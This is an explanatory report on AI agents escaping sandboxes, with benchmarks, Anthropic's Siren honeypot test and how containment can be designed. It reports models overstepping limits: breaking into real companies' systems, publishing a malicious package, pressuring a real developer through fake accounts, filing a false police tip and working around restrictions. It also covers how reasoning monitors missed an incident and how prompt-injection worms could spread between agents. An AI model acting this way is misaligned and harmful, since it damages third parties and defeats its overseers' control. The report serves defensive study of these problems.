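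Wang and colleagues also gave two models six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours and showed no clear sign of leveling off, so a short session limit would hold it back more than it would Opus 4.6.

These scores measure ability with the companies' safety filters turned off. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward a working attack, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it ran any commands.

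Newer models score higher on ExploitGym. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces OpenAI's figures for the whole benchmark: 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. In May, Mythos Preview had led with 157 tasks, or 17.5%, though the test conditions may have differed. The figures show that models are getting better at building attacks, but they don't measure how often models escape containers, because more than three quarters of the tasks involve ordinary programs or part of a web browser instead of the kernel.

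### Unknown flaws and stronger boundaries

There appear to be no published SandboxEscapeBench scores for models released since the spring of 2026. More recent tests cover the ability to find previously unknown flaws, which the benchmark leaves out.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can find such flaws in a wide range of well-secured systems and build new attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. This puts it in the company's "Critical" category for hacking ability. In its account of how it assessed Astra, OpenAI explains that a model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

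In one expert-led test, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser, combined them to escape the browser's sandbox, and ran commands on the host, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to root. A browser's sandbox confines code from web pages and differs from a container, so the result can't be used to estimate how often models escape containers. It shows that a model can break through a carefully designed security boundary even when no one has planted a flaw for it to find.

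Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in an outside evaluation, Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code inside the browser process. The testers had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a complete attack on a normal browser would have required another flaw to escape the sandbox.

The clearest public test of a model against a virtual machine is still the one by Trail of Bits, in which GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary virtual machine but not Firecracker. The engineer ran the agent on the host and let it log in to the virtual machine from there, because its attacks were likely to crash the virtual machine. This setup gave the agent a chance to cheat, so the engineer planned to examine any successful attack.

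The model also found several flaws that it did not use. One required the virtual machine's display, which the engineer had turned off. Another involved the host's printing service, but a Linux feature that limits which files a program can reach blocked the attack. Removing features and restricting permissions closed off some routes in this test, although the model eventually found others.

No public test appears to have checked whether a model can break out of gVisor. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that current isolation methods are not sufficient and mentions documented flaws in gVisor's network code, but those flaws do not show how easily a model could find a new one. The paper's best evidence is actual escapes by agents, and it cites these only from containers and virtual machines.

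Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products and found clear architectural differences between microVMs, user-space kernels and containers, but not between products of the same type. None of their six measures was an attack by a model. A provider choosing between gVisor and Firecracker must still rely mostly on arguments about their design, along with one engineer's test of Firecracker.

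## Tests and incidents that show whether models leave when they can

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether models can escape a sandbox when told to, not whether they are inclined to leave unasked. Models that leave unasked usually do so because something outside would help them finish a task. Inclination matters as much as ability to a bookkeeper who asks a model for average salaries, because the bookkeeper will never tell it to escape.

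When a model stays inside an ordinary sandbox, it may have respected the boundary, or it may have looked for a way out and failed to find one. Siren, a test that Anthropic published on November 24, 2026, makes these cases easier to tell apart by giving every sandbox a deliberate weakness.

### How Siren works

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Claude receives a routine task in a weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help with the task. According to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026), the tasks come from software development and operations, and the bait is a credential, a file or a service that resembles the internet.

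Anthropic's Siren honeypot system has 26 weakened sandboxes, including ordinary containers, gVisor containers and virtual machines. They run inside a hardened outer sandbox, so a model that escapes one still cannot affect real systems, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

The prompt contains "tempters", such as a deadline, a warning about the consequences of failure or a request to search thoroughly, but no statement that the model may leave. The combinations make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model gets the same test. Anthropic tested six Claude models on them without the safeguards it adds to its products.

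Siren has two main measures. The first is reaching outside, which means that a model accesses, or tries to access, anything beyond the boundary. The second is misaligned use, which means that the model then uses what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Some behavior falls between the two, when a model uses outside material that the task might plausibly permit.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has to produce a payroll report but has no password for the payroll database. Listing the files in a folder on the host would count as reaching outside the sandbox. Logging in with an administrator's password from that folder would probably count as misaligned use, since nobody gave the agent that access.

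### Newer models still reach outside

The newest models in the test were Claude Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. They reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, or roughly 10 to 27 scenarios each. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, gives the same range for misaligned use and compares it with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was in between, at 12.7%.

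Anthropic found a similar difference in a separate escape evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios. Faisal reports that Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better. Its researchers think examples in the training data and training exercises about boundaries may have helped.

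An agent that reaches outside its sandbox can do harm even without misaligned use of what it finds. If it reads a host folder and does nothing further, the folder's contents are still in the model's context and perhaps in a stored transcript.

Deadlines and cost warnings had little effect on how often the models reached outside. Removing them changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Some prompts also gave the model wide powers over the machine it was working on, or asked for a thorough search and a list of everything checked. Removing those instructions had a much larger effect, lowering the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

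This suggests that agents sometimes reached outside the sandbox because they misunderstood their instructions. A developer who tells an agent that it controls the whole machine probably means the sandbox, but the agent may take this as permission to use anything it can reach. Developers write such instructions for good reasons, often because an earlier agent gave up too soon.

### Whether the models behaved better because they suspected a test

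A model that recognizes Siren as a test might behave better in it than it would in real use. *When an agent can escape*, an anonymous commentary (claudenews, 2026), cites this as one of Anthropic's own cautions about the newer models' results. Other studies indicate roughly how large the effect could be, but none of them used Siren.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 would take a forbidden shortcut in a coding task designed to tempt it. It did so in 34% of runs. After peralice added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely changed the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

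Anthropic also looks for test awareness inside its models, using tools that read their internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's figures from its automated behavior audits. The readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the models' behavior.

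These figures make it risky to treat the fall from 25.8% to about 1% as evidence of better character. But awareness probably does not explain the whole fall. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness scores in the audits, yet Mythos 5.1 misused outside material at least eight times as often in Siren. Even if the newest models suspected a trap, they still reached outside in a fifth or more of the scenarios.

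### Three measures that reduce reaching outside

The simplest safeguard is to describe the sandbox and its rules to the model. Anthropic stated the type of sandbox and listed six rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. One rule told the model to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". Together, these additions made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox.

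The newest models' rates fell to about 2% or less, a cut of roughly 90% or more, so the 68% figure must belong to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, the two models that misused outside material most. Written rules seem to help least with the models that misuse such material most. The rules also work only if the developer knows where the boundaries are and the model obeys. A prompt injection could tell it to do something else.

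The second measure is auto mode, a feature of many Anthropic products that checks an agent's actions before they run. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that auto mode blocked 96% to 100% of cases of misaligned use in offline replays. A replay uses a recording of what the model did, so the model cannot respond to a block by trying another way. Anthropic also tested auto mode on three real incidents from its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that it would have blocked two.

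Anthropic's third measure was a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. Without one, a model that finds a weakness can exploit it or give up on the task, and either way the operator may not learn of the problem. The tool lowered the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by 7 to 33 percentage points. Someone still has to read the reports and repair the sandbox, and a model whose goal is to exploit a weakness has no reason to report it.

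With all three measures in place, the models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios. Misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

Faisal overstates the case in concluding that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren's sandboxes were deliberately built with holes, whereas a model in a sound sandbox would still have to find a way out even if it ignored every rule. According to 杨, Anthropic warns that the measures cannot replace careful configuration and quick repair of flaws, and that the rates don't predict how often models escape in real use.

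### Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. It searched 141,006 runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems at three organizations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

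The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the secret.

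Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. The company found a fourth incident in August while collecting material for METR, which has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not studied this case in depth |
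| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Continued for a while, then stopped |

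Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage Anthropic had identified by July. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Mythos 5 made the greatest effort. It tried to publish its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the fictional company might install it. That required an account, which required an e-mail address, which seemed to require a phone number. The model looked for money to pay for a number and tried credentials for online payment services, but failed. It then found a free e-mail provider and published the package.

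The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 systems that ran it was a security company's scanner, which checks new packages for malware. Mythos 5 collected the scanner's credentials and used them to get into the company's database.

Early in that run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then abandoned this concern, partly because it took the calendar date, in 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

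The models left through a connection that was already open, so these were not escapes in the usual sense. None of the three affected organizations raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the activity. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, so Anthropic took about seven months to find it.

### AISI's test with open internet access

On August 4, AISI reported another case involving Mythos 5. The task was again a capture-the-flag exercise on a simulated network, but this time the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, as they usually did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

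In one run, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts and used them to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI has since stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests.

AISI acknowledged in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that nobody had told the model to stay off the internet, so going online did not break the rules. In August, AISI was not sure whether the model understood that the developer was a real person.

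Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often justified an attack by arguing, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results, though Mythos 5 was worse.

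### Real websites and cases at other companies

The July incidents happened while Claude was under orders to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, also covers internal use. Claude had done four kinds of things on real websites:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form when it should not have
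- worked around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee
- used an outside web service to get around limits on its tool for fetching pages

Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic called the impact minimal and withheld many details to protect the sites. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

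In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (both October 2026).

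In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. These cases are better evidence of what a model is inclined to do than the July incidents, where the way out was open but the model had been told in its prompt that there was none. The behavior was also less alarming, and a hurried human assistant might have tried some of it.

Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot also disclosed incidents in July and August 2026. At OpenAI, a pause in September followed an agent's contact with a remote chatbot. An OpenAI research model that came to public notice in November had tried to get around network limits. The models in Anthropic's October cases also worked against a limit.

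### Misconfigured tests, training, or disregard of limits

Anthropic first explained the July incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The setup supports this, since Claude was wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access, one fictional target had a real company's name, and the exercise called for an attack. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

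Anthropic also reviewed recent evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox tools. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it found no case of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited several misconfigurations, without compromising anything outside the sandbox.

A misconfiguration let the models reach real systems, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 looked for money to buy a phone number. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew much of its first explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

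The main evidence came from resampling, in which the researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, changed the evidence it saw and watched what it did next. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the internet was real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the incident, without the earlier conversation. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could evidently recognize the signs that the systems were real but discounted them when they conflicted with its task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it uses the term "recklessness" for the willingness to risk harm to complete a task.

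The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission to attack the real company, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it didn't have permission. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real before drawing the wrong conclusion. It deserves less credit for stopping than Anthropic first gave it, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

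Another possible cause is training that rewards persistence, as OpenAI's training sometimes did before the attack on Hugging Face. To test this idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organizations' systems. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

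The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce this behavior, but it is less clear whether that happened in Mythos 5. During a freeze in April, Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of its training environments, including broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and it admits that some flawed environments got through. But when it looked for the source of the biased reasoning, it found no single cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during training.

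The evidence that a model disregarded limits it knew about is strongest for Mythos 5, because two organizations reached similar conclusions from separate incidents. It is weaker for Opus 4.7, which responded to questions of permission. But Anthropic found no sign that any model in its four incidents had a goal beyond the assigned task, tried to hide what it had done, or worked with other agents.

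Anthropic built simulated versions of these incidents to compare its models. In a copy of the capture-the-flag exercise that could not be solved inside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before taking such an action, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of their training or because they detect that they are being tested.

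Some of the remedies take little effort. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution, since a model with an impossible task tends to look outside the exercise for one. It also asks them to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but a claim that there is no connection would be false and would give the model a reason to think that whatever it finds is part of the exercise.

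Monitoring the models' reasoning is less dependable. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to also classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught such behavior reliably. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's output describes its environment as fake.

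## Whether sandbox design can hold a more capable, possibly misaligned model

Models have escaped sandboxes through open connections, outdated software and permissions granted by mistake. Operators know how to fix all of these, so these incidents do not show whether a well-built sandbox could hold a more capable model that was trying to escape. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that security practitioners mostly blame the incidents on companies skipping basic precautions, while many AI safety researchers blame a failure of alignment, which they expect to become harder to fix as models learn to reason covertly.

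### Failures with known remedies

Many of the failures were ordinary. At OpenAI, many runs shared one writable package server and one credential. The cryptographer Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that when OpenAI rebuilt that server in July, it left in place a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), believes that a downloadable model from 2025 could have made the same kind of escape with suitable hacking software built around it. If he is right, the escape depended more on flaws in the sandbox than on how capable the model was.

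Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They expect extra spending on control, meaning measures that limit what agents can do, to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. They also find it encouraging that the agents' misconduct became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. However, an agent that hid its traces well would not appear in that evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan do not consider the problem solved, since control methods will have to improve along with the models, and they admit that they had been too confident that companies would take even basic precautions.

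Sandboxes also compare well with safeguards that depend on a model's judgment, because a rule that blocks a network address works the same way however persuasive the attacker is. In August 2026, Rehberger attacked Claude Code's auto mode and reported success about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison agrees with Rehberger that unattended agents should run in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox, with restricted outbound traffic and no access to credentials.

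### What a verified kernel proves

Testing can reveal flaws in a kernel, but it can't show that none remain. The developers of seL4, a small kernel, proved mathematically that its C code follows an abstract specification of its behavior. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) published this computer-checked proof, the first of its kind for a complete general-purpose kernel.

This was feasible because seL4 is small. It is a microkernel, so file systems, device drivers and network code run as ordinary programs outside it. The Australian research institute NICTA (2013) gave seL4's size as 8,830 lines of C, compared with tens of millions in Linux. NICTA's researchers also proved a property called noninterference, which roughly means that one program's actions cannot affect what another observes unless the kernel's configured policy lets information flow between them.

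The original proof assumed that the compiler, which turns C code into processor instructions, worked correctly. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now also checks those instructions on some types of processor, so the proof no longer depends on the compiler there.

In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs with support from the NCSC, completed the main set for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm processor design. It had already proved that seL4 follows its specification on AArch64 and that programs cannot change data without authorization. The new proof shows that programs also cannot obtain information without authorization.

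seL4 can also act as a hypervisor and run Linux in a virtual machine. A provider could therefore give the bookkeeper's script an ordinary Linux system with a verified kernel underneath. In the August 2026 test by Trail of Bits, the model's last escape from an ordinary virtual machine depended partly on two flaws in KVM. A verified kernel doing KVM's job would probably have broken that chain.

### What the proofs leave out

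seL4's confidentiality proof covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data, but not information that leaks through timing. Its developers acknowledge that their hardware model omits some channels and that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute". Such a proof would not rule out the attack that exploited the processor to recover an encryption key on Google Cloud.

The proofs also assume much about the machine. Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware and some low-level assembly code were correct. NICTA's proof required operators to disable direct memory access, which lets devices such as disks and network cards read and write memory without involving the processor. Cloud servers normally depend on it for speed. Proofcraft has only started the AArch64 proof for system initialization, the process that sets up the machine before programs run.

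For an AI sandbox, the most serious limit may be the policy. NICTA's theorem concerns "intransitive" noninterference, which allows information to travel in steps. For example, a policy can forbid a direct connection between a sandbox and the internet but let both exchange data with a package server. Information can then reach the internet through the server, and the theorem still holds. OpenAI's first message board used only requests that the package server accepted, so it would also have worked on a verified kernel.

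A guest copy of Linux and the programs that supply it with disks and a network would keep their own flaws. Those flaws would matter less if the verified kernel confined each program to what it needed. A provider would still have to decide what each program needs, and the kernel's proof does not cover that decision.

### When AI repairs the sandbox

Defenders can use the same skills as attackers. Trail of Bits built Buttercup, a system that finds and patches software flaws automatically, and won the $3 million second prize in the AI Cyber Challenge held by DARPA, the US defense research agency. After its test of virtual machines, the company also reported four unfixed flaws to the developers of QEMU and the network library.

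A defender can search a program for flaws before releasing it and delete a risky feature instead of repairing it. For a small program such as Firecracker, repeated searches might eventually leave few flaws that a model of a given ability could find.

Defenders face two delays. A fix doesn't help until it is installed, as the delayed fixes in the Trail of Bits test showed. Developers also have to put their newest model in a sandbox before they can use it to search that sandbox for flaws, so the first search relies on a weaker model. If the new model is misaligned, it might find a flaw and not report it.

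### Openings that useful work requires

Others doubt that better engineering will be enough. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, security expert Schneier (2026) says of the idea in the title, "It won't work." He was endorsing Trail of Bits' conclusion from its test that an off-the-shelf virtual machine gives an agent too much software to attack.

That software is there because people need to move files in and out of the machine, see what the agent is doing, and usually give it some network access. The bookkeeper, for example, needs to get the payroll chart out.

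A connection can also give a sandboxed model the use of other machines without the operator intending it. Willison asked Claude Fable 5 to test a product that creates virtual machines. The model's sandbox, a Firecracker microVM, could not run another virtual machine inside it, so the model used its access to a GitHub repository to run the tests on GitHub's computers and collected the results. Willison welcomed this as a creative solution. A misaligned model with the same access would have had a second computer outside its sandbox without needing to escape.

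The pressure to grant such access is growing. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that it now did so routinely because its developers got more done with it. It says that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing.

Limiting which services an agent can reach doesn't limit what it can do there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym's agent whose permissions limited which booking service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI therefore recommends tying each permission to a particular person, action and resource. That would help the bookkeeper's firm, though someone has to write those rules for every service the agent uses.

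The model's answers leave the sandbox because the user asked for them. A misaligned model could put a wrong salary in the payroll report or hide a weakness in a program that the firm later installs. It could also manipulate people directly. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, places three incidents at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control, including the one in which the Claude agent used social engineering during AISI's tests.

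A model's answer can contain code that attacks the software displaying it. ChatGPT can show small web applications in a walled-off part of its page. Willison recounts that Parameter Labs found a flaw that let code in such an application reach the surrounding page. If another signed-in user opened a shared link, the code could take that user's private data or act in their name. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward. The attack ran in the user's browser, so a stronger boundary around OpenAI's hosted interpreter would not have stopped it.

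### Seven problems from 2017

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, anticipated much of this. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at most mental tasks, and they divided its containment into seven problems:

- working out what the AI might want and be able to do
- balancing security against convenience
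- choosing the barriers
- deciding what information to keep from the AI
- dealing with human error and manipulation
- setting tripwires that shut the AI down
- keeping the system secure when one barrier fails

They saw containment as a way to test systems while developers worked on AIs that would share human values or accept correction, not as a way to hold an AGI indefinitely. They checked a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. They saw no reason to think any of these products could withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence.

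Disconnecting the computer from the internet would not be enough either. An AI could still tamper with the tests, the monitoring systems or the hardware. It might also hide messages in images it produced or in patterns of electricity use.

Babcock and colleagues distinguish three levels of containment by how much of a burden they impose. Light containment uses convenient tools such as virtual machines and firewalls, and would include today's hosted interpreters. Medium containment adds a modest burden, for example by stopping the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment might limit the AI to a few yes-or-no answers, shuffled to prevent hidden messages. The bookkeeper could learn whether average pay exceeds a certain amount but could not get a chart. Babcock and colleagues expected competing developers to reject heavy containment because it would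 make them fall behind.

They assumed that researchers would control everything a contained AI learned, and that only a few carefully screened people would deal with it. Both advantages have largely disappeared. Today's models learn from vast amounts of public text, including security research, and OpenAI's agents had even read a paper about the test they were taking. Companies also offer their models to the general public.

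Heavy containment is meant for an AI that can use any theoretically possible attack, and current models fall well short of that. GPT 5.6-Cyber, for example, did not escape Firecracker. Babcock and colleagues recommended combining different kinds of barrier, so that an attacker could reach the outer ones only after breaking the inner ones. That advice still holds if the barriers are really different and the contained agents cannot help one another.

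### Instructions that pass between sandboxes

Green raises a problem that remains even if every barrier works. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and Willison quotes Green describing "two halves of a worm" for AI agents: a message that takes over an agent, and an agent that carries the message to others. Green sees both halves in the notes that OpenAI's agents left in the package cache, and argues that e-mail, shared documents or chat services could carry such messages between people's personal agents.

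Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant reads a supplier's e-mail, follows an instruction hidden in it and sends the same instruction to the firm's clients. If the clients' assistants also follow it, the attack spreads through permitted messages without any assistant escaping its sandbox.

The comparison with OpenAI is limited because its agents worked on the same tests, often had impossible tasks and were inclined to help their peers, whereas the bookkeeper's assistant has no such reason to trust a supplier's e-mail. Researchers at OpenAI have shown that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections, but Green had not seen a case outside research.

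Whether such a worm spreads depends on how many messages each captured agent can send. If one recipient in 1,000 obeys, each captured agent must reach more than 1,000 others for the worm to spread. Limits on outgoing messages could therefore stop a worm even if models still sometimes fail to recognize prompt injection. But if an attacker finds wording that works on one recipient in ten, each captured agent needs to reach only a little over ten others.

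### How small risks add up

Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of escaping the sandbox in each run, independent of the other runs. The chance that it stays inside for all *N* runs is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 0.001 and *N* is 1,000, this is about 63%.

If a second barrier has the same failure rate and fails independently of the first, a run gets through both with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape falls to about 0.1%.

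Large developers do far more than 1,000 runs. Anthropic's July search of its cybersecurity evaluations covered 141,006 runs. Across that many, two independent barriers would leave a 13% chance of at least one escape, and a third barrier would reduce the chance to about 0.01%.

The 0.001 figure is only an illustration. Nobody has published a measured escape rate for a well-maintained commercial sandbox, and the rate would depend on the model and how much time it had.

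Barriers are not independent if one flaw can defeat both. Two nested containers can fail together if they use the same kernel, and two network filters can make the same mistake if they use the same code to read addresses. Suppose each barrier fails in one out of 1,000 runs, but in one out of ten cases where a run gets through the first barrier, the same flaw also takes it through the second. The chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs is then nearly 10%, about a hundred times what it would be if the barriers were independent.

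Shared notes cause a different problem because they let runs divide the work. Suppose a sandbox has two barriers and 1,000 runs happen one after another. Once a run gets through the first barrier, it leaves instructions, and every later run starts at the second. The two successes needed for an escape no longer have to happen in the same run.

| Setup | Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 runs |
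|---|---|
| One barrier | 63% |
| Two independent barriers | 0.1% |
| Two barriers, with a flaw in common in one case out of ten | 10% |
| Two independent barriers, with notes shared between runs | 26% |

OpenAI's agents worked much like those in the last row. Two good barriers can lose most of their effectiveness if agents can leave each other notes.

Runs can also be linked because they share a sandbox. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the sandbox has a flaw every run would find, and that otherwise no run can escape. The chance of any escape in 1,000 runs is then 0.1%, but if one run escapes, they all do. The operator therefore learns little more from 1,000 runs without an escape than from one. Those runs are also weak evidence about the next model, which may find flaws that the current one cannot.

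### What each design gives up

The arithmetic favors designs that keep both barriers and runs independent. Each of the main options costs the user something.

| Design | What it helps prevent | What the user gives up | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Sending data out or attacking outside systems | Web pages, live databases and new software | Attacks on the host and harmful answers |
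| Brokered access, in which a program outside the sandbox checks requests and adds keys | Contact with unapproved services and theft of keys | Services that nobody has approved, and time for setup | Misuse of approved services and flaws in the broker |
| A new microVM for each run | Reuse of files and programs left by earlier runs | Saved work and a quick start | Notes on shared services and flaws in the host |
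| Separate credentials for each run | Use of another run's access | Simple administration and easy sharing | Misuse of whatever the run's own credential permits |

Calculating average salaries for the bookkeeper requires few of the capabilities these designs remove. The application can put one spreadsheet in a new microVM with no network, collect the answer and delete the microVM. But a coding agent that downloads software and works on the same project for a week needs brokered access and some saved files.

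In November 2026, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers with optional access through a proxy. The proxy controls the permitted sites and the keys, much as Vercel's firewall does, so every sandbox that uses it relies on it for both. If many runs share one proxy that can store data, the runs may again be able to leave messages there.

Giving each run its own credential can reduce that risk if the credential lets the run read and write only its own files. It also makes misuse easier to trace. But the server has to enforce the separation, and OpenAI's agents repeatedly found flaws in the server that checked their credentials. Separate servers would be safer but cost more.

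A sandbox can also do without most of the operating system. Willison built one that runs MicroPython, a small version of Python, inside a restricted environment called WebAssembly. He reported that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out. This was an informal test of an early release, but the approach is sensible for simple calculations. MicroPython lacks many of the libraries used for data analysis, so it would suit the salary averages better than a large forecasting model.

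None of these designs checks whether the model is answering honestly. A person can check a few salary averages against the spreadsheet, but finding a weakness deliberately hidden in a large program is much harder. Containment therefore works best when the model has a narrow task and people can verify the result.

### OpenAI's plan and the failures it admits

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI accepts that any single control may fail and calls for several independent ones. Its plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Several of the measures are direct responses to failures described in the same report.

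| Failure | Planned response | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through the package server | High-risk runs get no direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that caches web content | The cache is another connection |
| Runs shared a credential and a writable server | OpenAI removed the credential from new runs and will isolate, restrict or replace shared services | The plan does not commit to separate credentials for each run |
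| Agents gained root access on the virtual machines around their sandboxes | High-risk code must run in virtual machines, with separate network controls in the sandbox and the cluster | A model may find new flaws in the virtual machine |
| Staff let runs continue after early warnings | For serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Staff may wrongly dismiss an alert |
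| Training rewarded agents for getting around limits | OpenAI will discourage this in training and set thresholds for stepping in | Some tasks will still have no proper solution |

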